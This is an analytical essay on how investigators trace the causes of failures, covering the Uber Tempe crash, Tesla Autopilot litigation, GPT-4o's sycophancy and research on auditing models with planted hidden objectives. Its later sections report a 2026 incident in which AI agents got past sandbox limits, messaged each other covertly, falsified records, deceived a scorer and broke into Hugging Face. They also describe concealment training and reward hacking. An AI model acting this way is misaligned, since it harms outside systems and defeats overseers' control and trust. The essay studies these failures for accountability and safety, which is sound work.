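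The operator's inattention easily passes the counterfactual test. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in plain view under street lights. Police braking tests showed that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped before reaching her. Vasquez, who was streaming a television show, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

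The best-tested alternative is leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking on. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With the standard system on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, in Britain, re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. Uber later changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo system on.

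The evidence on supervision is less direct. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. That person was there to take notes on a laptop, but Vasquez would probably not have watched television next to a colleague. Uber also filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Regular checks would have stopped her only if she had also used her phone on earlier trips, which the report does not establish.

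Tracing the crash to regulators requires even more assumptions. Arizona let companies test with a person in the car without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan. The federal road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to send in assessments of their own safety but neither required nor evaluated them. Stricter rules in Arizona would have prevented the crash only if an official had noticed the risk of inattentive operators, Uber had acted on it, and the remedy had worked that night. It is reasonable to say that weak regulation made such a crash more likely, but nobody can show that stricter regulation would have prevented this one.

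Herzberg's own decision to cross passes the test, since the collision would not have happened without it. The Board could say only that methamphetamine may have affected her perception or judgement. Signs prohibited crossing there, but brick paving on the median strip looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the paving with rocks.

Several factors pass, or probably pass, but the test does not determine which of them is the probable cause. The Board chose the one closest to the harm, but it addressed its recommendations to those with the power to change how companies test self-driving cars. Two of the six were for NHTSA, two for Arizona, one for an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one for Uber.

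### Whether the operator took too much of the blame

Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that prosecutors had brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and that the company had quickly reached a settlement after Herzberg's death. Vasquez, the operator, faced a charge of negligent homicide, which according to ABC15 carried a prison sentence of at least a year. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

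Critics of this outcome can cite the Board's findings. The Board called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had nevertheless switched off the Volvo system, removed the second person, and made the remaining operator its main safeguard in an emergency. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and noted that Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. A company that gives hundreds of people a task that humans do badly should expect some to fail.

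However, Vasquez's inattention was partly deliberate. Uber had trained her in its policies, which prohibited phone use. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, and the Board described it as deliberate. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it.

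Both points can be right, because a person may be at fault for a failure that her employer should have planned for. The Board's wording is harder to defend. By law the Board does not assign blame, but a reader who sees one person named under "probable cause" and a company under "contributing" will probably take these labels as a ranking of guilt.

### What made the inquiry possible

Congress gave the Board the job of investigating transport accidents and publishing its findings. Under the Board's rules, an investigation is fact-finding with no opposing sides, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A company therefore has less to lose by being frank with the Board than with someone suing it. The Board worked alongside the Tempe police, who obtained Vasquez's streaming records from the video companies.

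The data existed because this was a test car, and Uber recorded almost everything, including the classifications and predicted paths, to improve its software. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules separately recorded the car's movements around the impact, and investigators confirmed that the two sets of data agreed. However, the Volvo modules recorded no classifications, so the Board depended on data that Uber supplied for the most important part of the timeline.

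The companies also took part in the inquiry. An NTSB investigator, an executive from Uber's self-driving unit and a technical adviser from Volvo made up the group that examined the driving system. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists the same Uber executive, Noah Zych, this time as head of system safety, in the group that examined Uber's operations. Investigators need people who know the system, and few outsiders did, but Uber therefore helped to establish the facts about its own safety practices. The Board wrote the conclusions itself and criticized Uber severely.

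Publishing an investigation's findings lets others check them. Anyone can compare the timeline with the design rules and see that the remark about jaywalking does not explain the misclassification. The New York regulator published too little about its Apple Card analysis for others to check it.

### A flight recorder for robots

Eight months before the crash, *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. "Black box" here has its aviation meaning of a device that preserves evidence, which is almost the opposite of an opaque system. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the machine's internal state. Winfield argued on Robohub (2021) that it would be more or less impossible to investigate robot accidents without one.

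*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The device, or equivalent software, would securely record sensor data, commands to the robot's moving parts, and its control decisions.

The Tempe case supports the emphasis on control decisions. A recorder that stored only speed, steering and braking would have shown that the car did not brake, and investigators might have suspected a failed sensor. They could rule that out because Uber's log contained the detections, classifications and predicted paths. But they could not have learned from even a full log why the classifier changed its output, or that Uber had removed the second operator and seldom checked its cameras. They learned about the company from interviews and documents. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe the recorder's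 data as material for a wider investigation.

### When the manufacturer holds the data

Other crashes end up in civil court, where the injured side has to obtain the evidence from the company it is suing. This happened in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a Florida jury decided in August 2025. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a system that assists the driver but requires constant attention. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

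The plaintiffs wanted data that Tesla called the collision snapshot. The Spokesman-Review reports that it showed exactly what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides Leon. Tesla said it could not find the data, so the plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. According to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, he examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

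PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded crash data to Tesla and then marked the car's own copy for deletion, so the mark does not prove that anyone singled out this crash. Tesla's failure to find its own copy is harder to explain. Electrek (2025), relying on trial transcripts, accuses Tesla of withholding the data and misleading the police. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there.

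The jury found Tesla partly liable, although McGee admitted he had been distracted. Tesla called the verdict wrong. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and says it departed from earlier cases in which Tesla had successfully put all the blame on drivers. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. The second argument closely resembles the Board's criticism of Uber.

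The lawsuit, unlike the prosecution in Tempe, produced a finding against the company, but it depended on a damaged computer surviving and on one hacker's unusual skill. The car had recorded the data, so a law requiring recorders would not have solved the plaintiffs' problem, which was that they needed a copy held by someone other than Tesla.

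## Causes that lie in training: ChatGPT's flattery and a test with a planted objective

The plaintiffs in the Tesla case needed a record of what one car had detected in its last seconds. A record of that kind could not have explained why ChatGPT started flattering its users in April 2025, because the cause lay in how OpenAI had trained the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what it thought went wrong, but nobody outside the company had the training records needed to check them. A month earlier, researchers at its competitor Anthropic had planted a fault in a model and challenged four teams to find it, so that the teams' answers could be checked against a known fault.

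### Five days in April

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

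That week OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, whose title uses the usual term for a model's flattery and undue agreement. The post briefly explained that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

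### How a reward can produce flattery

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores each answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several rewards, such as those for being correct, being safe and being liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each reward counts.

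The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and one answer points out the flaw while another praises the plan.

| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

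Training favours the honest answer when ratings count for 10% but the praise when they count for 40%, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest answer. OpenAI believed that something similar had happened with its update, whose changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

### What the tests missed

Before the launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a launch measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

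OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an exercise it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Several were more worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to its experts' vague unease, mainly because the trial users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

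The trial was poor evidence about flattery because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in that trial whether or not its answers were good. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on anyone having anticipated flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its metrics are good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

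### What OpenAI measured and what it judged likely

The rollback is the closest this case comes to a counterfactual test. ChatGPT flattered people after the update and gave what OpenAI describes as more balanced answers once the update was removed, so something in the update was responsible. But OpenAI published no figure for how much more often the updated model flattered people. The rollback also removed every change at once, including the new use of feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, so, like Uber's rerun of the crash data, it cannot show which of them mattered.

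OpenAI presented its more specific claims as judgements. In its "early assessment", each change may have played a part. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened generally.

OpenAI could have settled the question by training a version with each combination of the three changes, eight versions in all including one with none of them and one with all three, and measuring flattery in each. It tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so a few of these versions may already have existed, but it published no comparison. It did say that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Perhaps the flattery arose only from the combination, or perhaps one change was enough to cause it and nobody noticed because the tests did not measure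 flattery.

### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI published much better evidence about a far less serious problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, but use of the words jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. Many had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the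 rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could have produced some of the mentions of creatures without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards. Using Codex, its coding agent, it took answers the model had written to the same task during training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures, which nobody had intended.

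Goblins also turned up in conversations without the Nerdy personality, which was harder to explain. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. That is plausible, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, but some other change in training could have raised both rates. OpenAI also described a possible feedback loop, in which developers reinforce a model's tics by reusing its answers as examples for further training. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 did find many with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

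OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in one version of GPT-5.4. This removed the conversations in which goblins were most common, but it did not test whether the reward had caused the mentions. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a later model trained this way does not mention goblins, that would support the explanation, but it would not show which of the two changes worked. OpenAI's account does not report such a result.

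Even so, OpenAI measured far more here than it reported for GPT-4o. A program can count mentions of goblins, but someone has to decide whether a reply is flattery. OpenAI could also compare conversations that used the Nerdy personality, the suspected cause, with conversations that didn't.

### An objective planted on purpose

In both of these cases OpenAI investigated its own training, and nobody could say for certain whether it had found the right cause. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), avoided this difficulty by creating the cause themselves. Developers use reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude with a planted objective, which was to write whatever reward models supposedly like, even when this did not help the user.

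VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the researchers invented 52 biases for these reward models. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and another was a preference for a variable naming style that Python programmers usually avoid. An ordinary user would see only unrelated oddities.

Marks and colleagues trained their model in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described the 52 biases. They then trained it on answers that exploited the biases, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective when someone asked about it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages and largely copies them with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta.

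They also left five biases out of the training on answers, so that only the documents described them. If the model exploited these five anyway, it had learned something more general than a list of separate habits. The Llama copy did exploit them. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it on pairs of answers, one exploiting many biases and the other few. Another copy, which they trained only on the high-scoring answers, generalised less well to the five biases.

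### Four teams

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies through an API, and it failed despite a lot of effort. In an interview with VentureBeat, Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such an audit.

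The team with the API could collect examples of the model's odd behavior, but it could not search the training documents for chocolate or variable names, a search that would have turned up one explanation for both. It also could not examine the model's internal activity, and the model had been through training designed to make direct questions ineffective.

The comparison is suggestive but small. Only one team worked without the weights and the training data, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other three had both, so their success does not show which they needed.

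### Searching the training data

The search can be simple for an investigator who has the training data. If the model puts chocolate into a soup recipe, the investigator can search the training documents for "chocolate". A keyword search finds only documents that contain the word, but a semantic search can also find a document on "scoring systems that favour certain desserts", because it converts each passage into a list of numbers and gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. If several of the results describe biases in reward models, the investigator has a hypothesis to test. If it is right, the model should show other oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers, and the investigator can ask it a hundred questions to check.

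This works well when someone has written the cause down. The planted objective came from documents that described each bias in plain language, but GPT-4o's flattery probably has no such document. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the evidence would be a slight preference for agreeable answers across a huge number of ratings, and an investigator would need statistics to find it.

### Getting the model to write someone else's lines

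Concealment training mostly affects what a model writes as the assistant. A language model can also continue other kinds of text, and investigators use this to get around the concealment. They may have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". They may also give the model a passage that describes an assistant putting chocolate in recipes for no good reason and stops just before the explanation, then have the model continue it.

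According to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2% of the original experiment's samples revealed information about the biases when the model wrote the user's message, and 11.4% did when it completed a passage. At the second rate, an investigator who collects 20 completions has about a 91% chance of getting at least one that mentions the biases (1 − 0.886²⁰). But the other completions will contain different theories, and the investigator can't tell which is right without testing them against the model's behaviour.

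On the Llama copy, both methods worked before the concealment training but almost never afterwards. An investigator who relied on them would have found the objective in one model and missed it in a close copy.

### Splitting internal activity into features

A large language model represents the text it is processing as lists of thousands of numbers, and a single number in a list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of numbers. In the standard version, training looks for patterns and strengths that make this total as small as possible:

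|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the original list and f₁ to fₙ are the strengths of the features, which are never negative. The program gets the reconstruction x̂ by multiplying each feature's pattern by its strength and adding up the results. The first part of the total measures how far x̂ is from x. The second part is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.

For example, if the list is (4, 3) and the three features have the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6), the program can rebuild the list exactly with 4 of A and 3 of B, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of C alone, for a penalty of 5λ. It uses C because the penalty is lower. If C is active whenever the model is processing recipes and at no other time, it is much easier to interpret than the original two numbers.

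A person or another language model has to interpret the autoencoder's features by reading passages in which a feature is strongly active and giving it a label, which may be wrong or too narrow.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder, trained on the ordinary Llama model, to their copy with the planted objective. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's reply across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 most active features. One of these was active when the model put a country's population in brackets for no reason, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active where the training documents described the biases and where they mentioned an invented Oxford study of them.

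An investigator could use such a feature to search the training data. They would find a feature that the odd recipes and film recommendations share, rank the training documents by how active it is on each, and read the top ones. In this case, those would include the documents that planted the objective. This would work even if the investigator had not guessed that the oddities had anything in common.

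But no team followed this route with the Llama copy. The researchers who found the feature already knew the answer, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an audit. In the original Llama model, it was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so someone reading its label might have passed over it. Its activity is also only correlated with the biased answers. To show that the feature helps cause them, an investigator would have to suppress it and see whether the biased answers become less frequent.

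### Automated investigators

People cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, so researchers later had AI agents play it many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its features found the planted objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%.

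If each run has a 13% chance of success and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰). So if Anthropic pooled ten or more runs, the agents probably had trouble both finding the right answer and recognising it among the wrong ones.

These runs help separate the effects of the kinds of access that three of the human teams had received together. Anthropic found that feature analysis and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, an agent suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. But Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated the result. The agent also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not.

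In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

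| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations by another AI agent | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many replies with openings chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of unfinished text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all use a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques gave it no advantage, partly because it often did not use them. In two-thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the investigator never used it.

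Sparse autoencoders did little for the overall success rate. They helped in one notable case, a set of models that were sceptical about AI regulation, where the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them. After seeing features related to AI governance, it asked about particular laws. With text continuation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer because the model had learned to fake solutions that passed the tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed this behaviour.

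Some tools hindered the investigation. Models whose internal activity had been altered to make them more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following up these false reports.

A person can still catch things that an automated investigator misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage work at Anthropic. An AI agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, although it had usually flagged the individual conversations that were incriminating. The averages obscured those conversations because even the harmless models sometimes behaved erratically.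 The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

### From planted faults to unplanned ones

Real cases are likely to be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues warn in *AuditBench* that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas behaviour that comes from ordinary training may be more spread out. Their investigator also knew that someone had planted a behaviour and that there was one right answer. OpenAI had no such assurance about GPT-4o's flattery, to which several changes may have contributed.

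How the behaviour was planted also made a large difference. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% when the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% when they had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and in that case most of the added tools lowered the success rate. GPT-4o's flattery is closer to the second case in one respect, since it seems to have come from examples and scores. The high success rates on document-trained models may therefore have little bearing on it.

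Concealment, however, makes the test harder than the real cases. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery or GPT-5.4 to hide its goblins, and users noticed both. The difficult part was finding the cause, which *AuditBench* does not test, because its investigator succeeds by naming the behaviour. An investigator who reported that GPT-4o flattered people would have passed without telling OpenAI anything new.

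Researchers can also look for unplanned causes directly in the rewards. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases in a reward model and refine its proposals over several rounds. The method recovered known biases. It also found new, unplanted ones in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading publicly available reward model, which often preferred answers with redundant spacing or invented content. A model trained with such a reward might pick up the same habits, but testing this would require training one.

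The goblin case is the best evidence that developers can trace unplanned behaviour to training. OpenAI found the cause mostly by counting words and comparing scores, and did not describe using sparse autoencoders. The process took months, and GPT-5.5 was already in training before OpenAI had the answer.

### What access an investigator needs

Anyone with an account could notice ChatGPT's flattery or its mentions of goblins. They could have narrowed down the cause of the goblins by asking the same questions with and without the Nerdy personality, but nobody outside OpenAI could have learned that a reward gave higher scores to answers with goblins in them.

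Conversational tools succeeded in *AuditBench*, but investigators may still need access to the weights. The best of those tools require control over how a reply begins, or the ability to have the model continue plain text, and a company need not offer either to its customers. The benchmark also gave its investigator no way to search the training data, so it did not test one of the two tools that Anthropic's agents had found most useful. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only conversational access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

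An investigator with the weights but no training data could find that the same feature is active when a model recommends films and when it adds chocolate to soup. That would suggest a common cause inside the model, but the investigator would still lack the training documents. Similarly, replaying an agent's transcript can show how often a model repeats an action but not what in its training made the action likely.

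To explain GPT-4o's flattery, an investigator would have needed the users' ratings, the other rewards and how much each counted towards the total, before and after the update, as well as the full set of training texts. Sheshadri and colleagues published their Llama copy and its training data, so anyone with enough computing power can leave out the documents about biased reward models, repeat the training and see whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes. Only OpenAI could run the equivalent test on GPT-4o.

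## AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026: two investigations compared

ChatGPT's flattery reached people only as text, but agents act on other computers, so they can do more direct damage. They also leave more evidence. In two cases from July 2026, the transcripts included the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting or answering.

Agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, during a British government test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more than a thousand transcripts but could not rerun the main model. Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 many times from the same point in its transcript.

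### The warning in June and the attack in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known flaw that the agent must exploit to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they got past these restrictions and falsified some records of their actions.

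OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another on an internal system |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and notice the messages, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI finds that they have taken control of the internal system, takes it offline and resumes testing |
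| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 to 21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it stops the tests, informs Hugging Face and makes the incident public |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. The alert of 27 June looks like the best missed chance, but stopping that one test would probably not have been enough. Nine days later, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the internal system, which erased the agents' messages, but new agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. An effective response required someone to recognise that the messages themselves were dangerous. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the messages' significance at the time.

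### OpenAI's three causes

To find out why the agents behaved this way, OpenAI searched chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of past training and test runs. It attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved, likely because an agent that cannot succeed as instructed has more reason to look for another way.

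Model results may not show which tasks can be solved legitimately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved with the intended flaw. That would be at least 270 tasks. If the creators are right, models have given correct answers to about 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so some of those answers may have come from undetected cheating.

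On persistence, OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could do and found that those allowed more were more likely to join the message board. This is better evidence than the count of tasks because OpenAI set the amounts itself. But an agent that runs for days also has more time to come across the board, so the result does not show that determination had an effect beyond that of longer runs.

To explain the messages, OpenAI examined how it had trained the models. It trains them to cooperate through an official tool, but in rare cases agents improvised other channels during training, which then reinforced the habit. During one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Agents also probed their surroundings for shortcuts increasingly often.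 In one training task, an agent received a positive reward after copying a hidden answer it should have worked out for itself.

These trends make it plausible that training was a cause of the behavior. To confirm this, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without those rewards and see whether it behaved better, but its report describes no such test. In preliminary tests, OpenAI did find that adding the system prompt and surrounding software its customers use could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. The sparse instructions in the original tests therefore probably contributed too, although OpenAI does not list them among its three causes.

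### Three outsiders and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, conducted the outside inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted.

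OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the benchmark contributed.

METR's evidence improved with the later visits. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search was less likely to find agents that stayed out of the attack, so METR could not use the sample to estimate what share of agents had joined. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected for contact with the message board. METR then examined the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and found that over 90% took part.

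METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it all the relevant transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in those transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if all 100 messages matched, about 3% of all messages could still have come from other agents. The check also could not detect messages missing from the collection, which OpenAI had also supplied.

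### Two accounts of the motive

The two reports disagree about the purpose for attacking Hugging Face that appears in the agents' messages and chains of thought. OpenAI describes a familiar kind of cheating, in which the agents looked online for the solutions to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked.

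METR's account fits the order of events. Agents on the board had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, so they no longer needed to steal them. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face would have records of other ExploitGym runs that would help them deceive the scoring program.

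The agents were wrong to think the scoring program made such a check. OpenAI ran none, so according to METR they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. If METR is right about the motive, the attack would probably not have happened without this mistaken belief. OpenAI does not include the belief among its three causes.

Some facts in OpenAI's report fit its own version. On 8 July agents asked one another for public material about the tests, and during the attack they downloaded private files from a similar benchmark. Such files could hold solutions or clues about scoring, so the downloads fit both accounts. About 700 agents took part, and some were probably looking for solutions while others were looking for clues about scoring. METR claims only that learning about the scoring was the more important motive.

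Neither account fully explains why agents took risks for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. OpenAI attributes much of the incident to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, but an agent that sacrifices its own score is not reward hacking. OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced cooperation explains this behaviour better.

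The disagreement affects what OpenAI should change. Keeping solutions out of the agents' reach would remove the motive OpenAI describes but leave the one METR describes. Removing the impossible tasks would help under either explanation.

### What the outside inquiry could not check

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from querying the model to run the most direct test of a cause, which is to change one condition and see whether the model still attacks. The encrypted copies still exist, so someone could run the test later in a secure setting.

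The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some information about the main model's training from METR's report. METR therefore could not confirm or correct the part of OpenAI's explanation that is based on training.

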